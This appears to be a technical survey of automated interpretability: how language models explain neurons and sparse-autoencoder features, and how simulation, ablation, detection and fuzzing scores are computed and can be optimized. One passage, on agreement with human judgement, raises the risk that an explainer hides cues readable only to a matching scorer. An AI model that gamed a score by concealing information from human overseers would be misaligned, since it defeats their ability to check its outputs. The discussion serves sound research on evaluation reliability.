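# Simulation and Detection Scores for Automated Neuron Explanations as Optimization Targets

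## How explanations of neurons and features are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in words, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. A typical description is a short phrase, such as "references to the 1980s". Models now produce millions of these descriptions, far more than people can check, so researchers automate the checking as well. Another model reads each description and tries to predict from it where the part will be active, and the description is scored on how well the model predicts this. Researchers first used the scores to measure descriptions, but they have since started trying to raise them, by keeping the descriptions that score best or by training models to write more like them, so it is important to know which qualities of a description raise its score.

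### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer contains a feed-forward network that expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result. A neuron is one entry of the longer list, and its value after the nonlinear function is its activation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines neurons this way and counts a neuron as active when its activation is positive. Because a neuron has an activation for every token of every text, a researcher can look for what the tokens with high activations have in common.

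The texts that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in very small networks. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own weighted combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the concepts must be sparse, so that few of them occur at once, and the network must tolerate some interference between them.

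Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to predict the next token thus favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, some neurons have no short, accurate description.

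Researchers respond by changing what they describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. Given the list of activations x for one token, it computes a non-negative number fᵢ(x) for each feature i and rebuilds the list as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is a fixed direction belonging to feature i and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest values for each token. In both versions fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and it plays the same part as a neuron's. "Unit" will cover both neurons and features from here on.

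Features tend to be much more specific than neurons. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Features also become more specific as dictionaries grow. In a dictionary of 512 features, the same team found one for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. They found three with 4,096 features and many more with 16,384. An explanation that was good enough for the single base64 feature would be too broad for any of the base64 features in the larger dictionaries.

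### The pipeline

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later work follows. The pattern has three roles: the subject model, whose units need explaining; the explainer, which writes the explanations; and the scorer, which tests them.

Researchers first run the subject model over a large body of text, record the unit's activation on every token, and keep passages where the unit is active. Bills and colleagues used 50,000 passages and kept the 20 on which each neuron was most active, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). Features need more text because they fire rarely. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collected activations over 10 million tokens, and in one SAE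 with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features per layer never fired.

The explainer then receives some of these passages with the active tokens marked, along with a prompt to describe the pattern concisely. Bills and colleagues gave it a list of tokens with their activations. Later pipelines mostly leave the text intact and put delimiters around the active words. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the explainer wrote that a feature active on phrases like "circle back" and "retreat" responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal.

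The choice of passages shown to the explainer can make an explanation too narrow or too broad before it is scored. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the most activating passages, it wrote concise, specific explanations that missed much of the unit's weaker activity. When they sampled passages from the whole range of activation, the explanations covered more, but some became too broad to mean much.

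In the last step, the scorer receives the explanation and new passages without their activations, and makes predictions about them. In the original method, the scorer is a simulator that predicts the activation on every token, and the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection and fuzzing, which require less compute, the scorer makes yes-or-no judgements about whole passages or marked tokens, respectively. With any of these methods, researchers have to keep the explainer and scorer separate. Bricken and colleagues designed their pipeline so that the scorer gets information about the activations only through the explanation. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided their text into three equal parts, drew the explainer's examples from one and ranked the explanations on another. An explanation that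 fits only quirks of the explainer's examples should then score poorly.

Models write and score explanations mainly because there are too many units for people to handle. Bricken and colleagues had a team member rate 162 units by hand, without knowing which were neurons and which were features, and called the work labour-intensive. GPT-2 XL, the subject of the original study and a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI published an explanation and a score for every one. SAEs added many more units. Paulo and colleagues released explanations for SAEs with 262,000 features each, trained on individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Gao and colleagues trained a single SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing such units, lets users search 50 million of them.

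EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million features of a GPT-2 model would cost about $1,300 with an open-weight model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. With this many features, the score is probably the only check that most explanations get.

### Explanations that are too broad, too narrow or too vague

A hypothetical feature in EleutherAI's post helps show what a score should do. The feature is active only on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Leo Gao, working on the original OpenAI project, had earlier found a real "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" had earned a high score for such a unit.

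Two quantities describe how well an explanation fits. Both treat it as a classifier that sorts texts into those it covers and those it does not:

- Recall is the share of the unit's activating texts that the explanation covers.
- Precision is the share of the texts the explanation covers that do activate the unit.

| Explanation of the "stop" feature | Recall | Precision | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
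| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | high | high | none |
| the word "stop" | high | low | generic |
| "stop" after "don't" | low | high | narrow |
| "stop" used emphatically | depends on the reading | depends on the reading | vague |

A generic explanation clearly covers more text than activates the unit. A narrow one covers only part of the text that activates it, and it loses more recall the more common the missing part is (here, "won't stop"). A vague explanation leaves unclear which texts it covers. For example, two careful readers could disagree about whether "stop used emphatically" includes "Stop right there!" or a flat "it won't stop raining". Until someone picks a reading, the explanation has no definite recall or precision.

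An explanation can be generic, meaning too broad, without being vague, meaning open to several readings. "The word 'stop'" is unambiguous but too broad to be right about the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reduces vagueness by having the explainer write in a small formal language, with separate operators for an exact string, all the forms of a word, and a conceptual category such as colours. This does not by itself make explanations less generic, since the exact-string operator applied to "stop" is just as broad as the English phrase. To catch that mistake, someone has to look at texts where "stop" appears but the feature does not activate.

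Both faults occur in practice. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) write in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic feature explanations tend to be overly broad. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague generalisations to giving each neuron a single description. That seems plausible for a neuron like the one that responds to both citations and Korean text, because a single phrase must either leave something out or be vague enough to cover everything.

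It is less clear whether scores encourage vagueness, since the evidence here is a passing remark and an example from one neuron. Atkinson and Feucht remark that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague. But Choi and colleagues list five candidate explanations for one neuron with their simulation scores, and the vague ones score far lower. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

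### How a score becomes a target

The vast majority of OpenAI's first explanations scored poorly, so the company invited other researchers to develop techniques for "generating higher-scoring explanations". Researchers have since developed such techniques, and they now use scores to guide their work in three ways.

In best-of-k selection, the explainer writes k explanations for a unit and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. The five candidates above came from such a procedure. A variant revises a single explanation over several rounds. EleutherAI suggested showing the explainer its earlier attempts and their scores so that it could "hill-climb a scoring objective". More recently, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that proposes competing hypotheses, tests them on purpose-written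 prompts and refines them against several metrics at once.

Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained a new explainer to produce similar explanations. They then used this explainer to label all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generating 25 candidates per neuron and keeping the one that scored best. Every label therefore reflects two rounds of selection by score.

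Automated scores are also used to compare dictionaries or methods. Bricken and colleagues used them, alongside human ratings, to argue that features are more interpretable than neurons. Paulo and colleagues propose using an SAE's aggregate scores to detect poor-quality dictionaries, and they report that larger dictionaries score higher. These comparisons favor SAE designs and prompts that score well, because people adopt the version with the higher average score. Nobody rewrites individual explanations to suit the scorer.

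Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A score can also go wrong in two simpler ways. It can rank explanations incorrectly, for example by placing "the word 'stop'" above the accurate explanation, whether or not anyone uses the score to select explanations. It can also give a respectable number to almost any explanation that mentions "stop", so that its absolute value carries little information even if its ranking is right. Goodhart's law is about what happens as selection gets stronger, so a single high-scoring bad explanation is weak evidence for it.

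Better evidence would be a score that keeps rising under selection while an independent measure of accuracy stays flat or falls. For the "stop" feature, a researcher could let the scorer pick from 5 candidates, then 50, then 500, and test each winner's predictions on texts not used in the scoring, including many with "bus stop" and "stop the car", to see whether the predictions improve as the scores rise.

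## Simulation scores and how they are computed

The simulation score is the oldest automated score, and most later ones either simplify it or are meant to correct it. Bills and colleagues introduced it in May 2023 to test GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and they also used GPT-4 as the simulator.

### What the explainer and the simulator see

The method uses 64-token excerpts from the kind of text OpenAI trained the subject model on. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI used 60,000 excerpts and showed the explainer 5 for each neuron, while Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 and 20. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the method to SAE features with a protocol that keeps the top 20 excerpts and shows the explainer 5 of them, so the 20 and the 5 may refer to different steps.

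Before showing the excerpts to the explainer, the researchers set negative activations to zero, scale the rest to run from 0 to 10, and round to whole numbers (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026). The explainer receives a list with one token and its number on each line. If a neuron is active on fewer than 20% of the tokens, the researchers also change the prompt to focus on the non-zero entries, so that the zeros do not obscure the pattern.

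The simulator receives the explanation and a new excerpt in the same list format, but with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. Its prompt also contains worked examples for other neurons and a reminder that most activations will be 0. At each "unknown", a language model assigns a probability to every token that could stand there instead. The researchers read off the probabilities of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The prediction for token i is then the probability-weighted average

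sᵢ = Σₖ k · pᵢ(k), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

where pᵢ(k) is the rescaled probability of the number k. Because the model computes the probabilities at every position in a single pass, one request yields predictions for the whole excerpt. A slower version sends a separate request for each token.

Averaging the possible activations, weighted by their probabilities, allows intermediate predictions. For example, if it is unclear whether an explanation covers a token, the simulator might put 80% on 0 and 20% on 10. The most likely value is 0, but the average is 2. If the probabilities are accurate, then over a large sample no other prediction from the same information correlates better with the true activations than the average does.

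The averaging requires access to the simulator's token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator because they could not get these probabilities from GPT-4. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the scorer, a Gemini Flash model, writes its predictions as a list of numbers between 0 and 10. The paper describes these as predictions for individual tokens, although its prompt specifies one number per piece of text. If the scorer follows the prompt literally, the score tests whether an explanation picks out the right texts but gives little information about which words in them matter.

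### From predictions to a correlation

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations sᵢ and the true activations aᵢ:

r = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[ Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² ]

Here s̄ and ā are the averages of the two lists. A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The sums run over the tokens of all the test excerpts together. Unlike an average of correlations computed separately for each excerpt, this pooled score also gives credit for predicting that one excerpt will be more active than another.

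The hypothetical "stop" feature from the previous section is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 3 on the first "stop" in the six-token text "They won't stop at the stop", where "won't" counts as one token.

| | They | won't | stop | at | the | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
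| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

For the accurate explanation, the simulator predicts a high activation on the first "stop" and a low one on the second. The averages are s̄ = 1.67 and ā = 0.5. The numerator is 19, and the two sums under the root are 51.3 and 7.5, so r = 19 / √(51.3 × 7.5) ≈ 0.97. For the generic explanation, the numerator is 16 and the sums are 85.3 and 7.5, so r ≈ 0.63. The whole difference comes from the false alarm on the second "stop". If the text had ended in "light", both explanations could have scored 1.

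The predictions do not have to be on the same scale as the activations, because replacing every sᵢ with c·sᵢ + d leaves r unchanged for any positive c. Multiplying by c scales the numerator and denominator equally, and d drops out when the average is subtracted. The method depends on this, because the simulator predicts on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10 and each neuron has its own range.

The score therefore doesn't drop if the simulator misjudges how strong the activations are overall, and a few very active tokens can determine most of it. In the example, the first "stop" contributes 15.8 of the 19 in the numerator. The score is also undefined when either list is constant. Given the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", a simulator might predict 0 for all six tokens, which would make the denominator zero. In a real test, other excerpts would normally add some variation.

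The definition has barely changed since 2023. *NeuronScope* still defines its score as the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations on held-out data.

### Random-only and top-and-random scoring

Bills and colleagues computed the correlation on two kinds of test set. Random-only scoring uses five excerpts drawn at random. Top-and-random scoring uses five of the neuron's most activating excerpts and five random ones. Later papers mostly quote top-and-random scores.

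Random text shows how the neuron behaves in general, but Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may not represent their activity. The problem is worse for features. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and the active tokens are scattered independently, five excerpts totaling 320 tokens have only about a 3% chance of including an active one. In the other 97% of tests, the true activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Including top excerpts guarantees some activity to predict and makes the score vary less from one sample to the next.

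OpenAI's other reason was polysemanticity. If a neuron has no short, accurate description, its random-only score will be low however good the explainer is. The researchers still wanted to know whether the method would work if polysemanticity were solved, and the top excerpts give some indication because they are more likely to share a theme. However, they can miss what a neuron responds to at lower activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which extends simulation to image models, describes a neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An explanation that mentions only snow could score well on the top examples and poorly over the neuron's whole range.

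It is debatable which score is closer to the truth. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls random fragments the true test when the sample is large. According to the paper, small random samples are likely to underestimate the correlation, because they usually miss the rare, very large activations that contribute so much to it. The paper's random-only scores were indeed far lower than its top-and-random scores. But top-and-random scoring makes it easier for generic explanations to score well, because five random excerpts rarely contain a near miss such as "bus stop".

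### Ablation scoring

A correlation treats a wrong prediction in the same way whether or not the error would matter to the subject model. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the method's gold standard. The researchers run the subject model with the simulated activations in place of the neuron's own and look at how much its output changes. With good simulated activations, the model should go on predicting nearly the same next tokens. The score is

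1 − 𝔼ₓ[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / 𝔼ₓ[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

In this formula, m(x) gives the model's next-token probabilities at each position of a text x. The term m(x, n = s(x)) gives the probabilities when neuron n takes its simulated activations, and m(x, n = μ) gives them when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation over all tokens. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over positions. It equals zero when the distributions are identical. The symbol 𝔼ₓ denotes an average over texts.

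The denominator measures how much the output shifts on average when the neuron is fixed at its mean, which discards all information about when the neuron is active. The numerator measures the average shift when the simulated activations are used instead. If these shifts are 0.004 and 0.001, the score is 1 − 0.001/0.004 = 0.75. Perfect simulation gives 1. Simulated activations that shift the output as much as the mean does give 0, and those that shift it more give a negative score.

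Researchers have to convert the simulator's predictions to the unit's own scale before inserting them into the model, a step that the correlation doesn't require. In the example above, the simulator predicted 8 for a token whose true activation was 3, so setting the feature to 8 would exaggerate its effect on the model.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, because the subject model has to run again with altered activations for every explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for the ablation score and relied on it for most of the paper. This finding is a fair basis for using the correlation to compare large groups of neurons, but weaker support for trusting it on any one neuron, because the two scores weigh errors differently. A large error on a token strongly affects the correlation even if the neuron has little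 influence on the model's prediction there.

Even a perfect ablation score would not show that an explanation describes the neuron's purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could be signalling that the next word should be capitalized, or incrementing a count of sentences. In either case, the explanation "periods" would let a simulator reproduce the activations exactly, so the model's output would not change and the explanation would get a perfect score even though it omits the neuron's purpose.

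### Agreement with human judgement

GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator in the original study, which raised the worry that an explanation might contain cues that help another copy of GPT-4 predict the activations but mean nothing to a person. Such an explanation would get a high score but be useless for its purpose. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry steganography, the term for hiding a message inside innocent-looking text.

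To check for this, OpenAI had contractors evaluate explanations, and the contractors preferred the ones that scored higher. This makes it unlikely that hidden cues produced most of the high scores. But the explanations came from a model that had not been trained to raise the score, so it would be risky to assume the same of a model trained for that purpose. As another precaution, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* uses different models to explain and simulate, because a simulator that matches the explainer may overestimate the quality of the explanations.

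Lee and colleagues provide a second comparison with human judgement. They tried five formats for the explainer's prompt. The first was OpenAI's list of tokens and activations. The other four kept the text intact and marked the highly active tokens with brackets, listed them after the text, or did both, with or without their activation values. Five of the researchers then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them, giving 240 evaluations per explainer model. All the neurons had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's study. The table gives the ratings next to the mean simulation scores for neurons chosen by the same rule.

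| Prompt format | Score, GPT-3.5 explainer | Rating, GPT-3.5 explainer | Score, GPT-4 explainer | Rating, GPT-4 explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original list | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Text, then list of active tokens | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Active tokens in brackets | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
| Brackets and list with values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

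With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, ranking the formats by score gives the same order as the raters' preferences, except that third and fourth place are swapped. With GPT-4, the formats scored about equally well, and the raters had no statistically significant favourite.

Simulation scores and human ratings stop agreeing when the two explainers are compared. With the original prompt, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raises the average rating by almost 0.9 points, while the simulation score falls slightly. With the format that people liked best, the same switch lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.23 and barely changes the rating. The comparison is imprecise because the samples of neurons differed and the raters judged each explainer's output separately, perhaps by a different standard. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about using simulation scores to compare explainer models, though they seem to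 work tolerably well for choosing between prompts.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which later sampled from this group, puts its size at about 1,700. The figures are compatible because "over 1,000" is only a lower bound, and 1,700 is probably closer to the actual count. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses 1,000 as its estimate, which gives 0.33% of the 307,200 neurons. Using 1,700 gives about 0.55%.

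OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that, by GPT-4's assessment, the explanation covers most of what the neuron does on the texts that activate it most. This is consistent with a correlation of 0.8, at which a straight-line fit between the simulated and real activations accounts for 64% of the variation (0.8 squared). The restriction to the most activating texts matters for the reasons given above. OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that there are many interesting neurons GPT-4 failed to explain well.

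The typical explanation scored far lower. Atkinson and Feucht report a mean top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.147 accounts for about 2% of the variation. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons evenly from all 48 layers, used OpenAI's prompt with GPT-4 as the explainer, and obtained a similar mean of 0.12, although their simulator was weaker.

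Bills and colleagues tested how much the explanations added to simple facts about individual words by comparing them with a token-lookup table, which predicts the neuron's average activation on each token regardless of context. For a second baseline, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. For the "stop" feature, suppose that one "stop" in five follows "don't" or "won't". The table would then predict 0.6 for both occurrences in the example text and 0 for everything else. These predictions are proportional to those from "the word 'stop'", so they get the same score, 0.63. There is reason to think that an explanation captures something about context only if it beats the table. The team also used the comparison to search for neurons worth studying, and Dan Mossing found several that depend on context this way, including some that respond to similes.

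Scores were lower in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. This is probably because early neurons depend more on the current token, which is easy to describe and simulate, while later ones depend on information the model has computed from the context.

Scores also depended on the sizes of the three models. Larger explainers wrote somewhat better explanations, and larger simulators made better predictions, though neither matched people. But Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. If so, the method worked worst on the largest models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

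A low score alone is not enough to tell whether the neuron has no short description, the explainer missed one that exists, or the simulator misapplied a good one. In OpenAI's human baseline, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so the explainer caused some of the failures. OpenAI also built "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known correct explanation, so a low score on them cannot be due to the lack of a short description. Lee and colleagues used 19 of these puzzles to compare prompt formats, too few to tell the formats apart with much confidence.

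A high score also doesn't rule out explanations that are too broad, a problem Leo Gao had noticed. EleutherAI says the score is biased toward recall, because a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. OpenAI partly addressed this in its revision experiments by having GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and then rewrite the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

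### Simulation scores for SAE features

The method needs nothing from a unit except a number for each token, so it applies to features without modification. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was among the first papers to use it for them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* sets out a protocol of this kind in full:

1. Take one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
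2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and have GPT-4 write an explanation from 5 of them.
3. Have GPT-3.5 simulate the feature on 5 other highly activating fragments and 5 random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the simulated and true activations.

Two details of the protocol affect what the scores mean. First, the random fragments must have some variation in activation, so the feature is active somewhere in each of them. This avoids using uninformative text, but it also means that explanations are never tested on fragments where the feature is inactive throughout. Second, the protocol excludes any feature that varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest features, which are often the most specific, get no score and do not affect the average.

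In the 2023 paper, features scored higher than the baselines. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that these included neurons, random directions and the directions of greatest variation in the activations. Features also had higher random-only scores, most clearly in the early layers. Features are active on fewer tokens than the baselines, so random-only scoring probably understates their advantage. Scores declined in later layers, as with neurons.

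Anthropic's version, by Bricken and colleagues, appeared at about the same time. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the team scored all 4,096 features of one dictionary and sampled excerpts from different activation levels as well as the top ones. An explanation therefore had to account for some of a feature's weaker activity to score well. This is closer to what random-only scoring was meant to test, and it does not depend on finding rare activations by luck. The team also computed a second score based on which next tokens each feature makes more or less likely. This partly addresses the problem of the period neuron, because two features that activate on the same text can promote different tokens.

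Token use and running time limit how many features can be simulated. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* lists about 24,000 prompt tokens for simulation and a running time of 74 seconds for five examples. At that speed, simulating the 16 million features of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary one after another would take more than 37 years.

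## Detection and fuzzing scores and how they are computed

Simulation is slow because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI replaced these predictions with two kinds of yes-or-no question. In detection, the scorer judges whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it.

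### Explanations as classifiers

Paulo and colleagues justify using yes-or-no questions by noting that features are almost always zero. A predictor given only whether a feature is active could predict the feature's average non-zero activation when it is on and zero when it is off. They argue that this could capture most of the variation in a sparse feature, so a good explanation should work as a binary classifier that separates activating from non-activating text. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what makes an ideal explanation, and they present this standard as their choice.

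A short calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance over all tokens is p(1 − p)μ² + pσ². The on-off predictor captures the first term and misses the second, so the share it captures is

(1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

For a rare feature, p is close to 0 and the share is close to μ² / (μ² + σ²). If the activations average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the predictor captures 80% of the variance, and its predictions correlate at about 0.89 with the true activations. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, it captures only half. So even for a rare feature, the predictor works well only if the activations are fairly similar in strength whenever the feature is on.

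By this standard, an explanation gets no credit for predicting how strongly a feature responds. If the "stop" feature were twice as active on "won't stop" as on "don't stop", an explanation that mentioned this would score no higher than one that left it out.

### Detection

To build a detection test, researchers sort the passages that activate a feature by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw the same number from each. Weakly activating passages count as much as strongly activating ones, whereas OpenAI's top-and-random test included the weaker ones only by chance. The non-activating passages are a random sample of text in which the feature's activation is zero.

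The scorer receives the explanation and five passages in random order, with no active words marked. It returns a list with a 1 or 0 for each passage. Each passage has the same chance of being activating, regardless of the other four, so the scorer cannot work out the answers by elimination.

The prompt also includes worked examples, one of which uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The answer key marks a passage about a tight end and another about tackles and a guard as matches, but not one about a defensive end. No obvious reading of the explanation gives all three answers, so the example is a poor guide to how literally the scorer should take an explanation.

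Researchers then compare the answers with the feature's actual activity. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

½ (TP/P + TN/N)

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, TP/P and TN/N. P is the number of activating passages in the test, and TP is the number of those that the scorer accepts. N is the number of non-activating passages, and TN is the number of those that it rejects. The two rates count equally even if the test has more passages of one kind. In EleutherAI's first version, with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, a scorer that accepted everything would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, which makes balanced accuracy the same as ordinary accuracy.

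Suppose 60 of the 100 activating passages for the "stop" feature contain "don't stop" and the other 40 contain "won't stop". Given the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", a careful scorer accepts the 60 "don't stop" passages and rejects everything else. The score is ½ (0.6 + 1) = 0.8, so missing 40% of the activating passages lowers the score by 0.2.

Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures "both the precision and recall of the explanation" because the test includes non-activating passages. The first rate in the formula, TP/P, is the recall of the explanation as the scorer applies it. The second rate is not precision, and how well it substitutes for precision depends on which non-activating passages the test contains, as the next section explains.

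Detection also penalizes errors less than simulation does, because the scorer does not have to identify which word activates the feature. Suppose an explanation describes the "stop" feature as "negative contractions such as 'don't' and 'won't'". Every activating passage contains one of these, so the scorer would accept all 100. If one random passage in ten also contained a negative contraction, the score would be ½ (1 + 0.9) = 0.95, even though the explanation names the wrong word.

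### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is meant to catch this kind of mistake. The scorer receives five passages at a time, as in detection, but delimiters mark certain tokens in each passage. It judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation, and a passage is wrong if even one of them doesn't. The name comes from software testing, where programmers feed a program random or malformed input to expose faults.

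In the correctly marked passages, the delimiters surround the tokens on which the feature is active. Researchers have made the wrongly marked passages in two ways. EleutherAI's first version took activating passages and marked random tokens on which the feature was inactive. The number of marked tokens matched the average across all the examples, so the scorer could not tell the passages apart by counting marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues also describe this approach. The version on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page marks random tokens in non-activating passages, in the same proportion as in the activating ones. EleutherAI's current code offers both methods and uses non-activating passages by default.

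| Test | Items the scorer should accept | Items the scorer should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, July 2024 | 50 activating passages, 5 per decile | 20 random non-activating passages |
| Detection, later paper | 100 activating passages, 10 per decile | 100 random non-activating passages |
| Fuzzing, July 2024 | 50 activating passages, correctly marked | 20 activating passages, wrongly marked |
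| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia | 100 activating passages, correctly marked | 100 non-activating passages, randomly marked |

If every passage activates the feature, the scorer can't use subject matter to spot the wrong items and has to identify which words activate the feature. If the wrong items come from non-activating text, the scorer can often reject them because the passage is about something else, as in detection. Two fuzzing scores are therefore hard to compare unless both tests made their wrong items in the same way. The marks may also reveal some answers, which a later section covers.

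When EleutherAI inspected individual features with the harder version in July 2024, fuzzing and detection mostly agreed on the activating passages, but the scorer, Llama-3 70B, "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked ones. The team suggested that the task might be too hard, which it found concerning because random tokens should be easy to reject. The later paper reports a median fuzzing score of about 0.76 in its main set-up. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong items, a scorer must reject at least 52% of the wrong ones to reach 0.76, so the failure was less complete in the later tests.

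### Why the two scores belong together

Paulo and colleagues advise evaluating an explanation with both scores, because together they can show whether the scorer's answers are right for the right reason. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score is a sign that the explanation identifies the right passages but describes the wrong words in them. The explanation about contractions, for instance, scored 0.95 on detection above. In fuzzing, the correctly marked passages have delimiters around "stop", which is not a contraction, so a careful scorer rejects them. It also rejects nearly all the wrongly marked ones, so the fuzzing score is about 0.5.

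An explanation can also score high on fuzzing but low on detection. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, the explainer described verbs that connect a subject to further information, often in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The feature is active on the word "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer correctly accepted the passage when "is" was marked. When it saw similar passages without marks, it rejected activating ones and accepted others that contained "is" but where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the explanation is specific enough about the tokens but too vague about their context.

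This example suggests that fuzzing alone can give a high score to an explanation that identifies the right kind of word but not the conditions under which that word matters. The "stop" feature has the same structure, which is a reason for caution about explanations with only a fuzzing score.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

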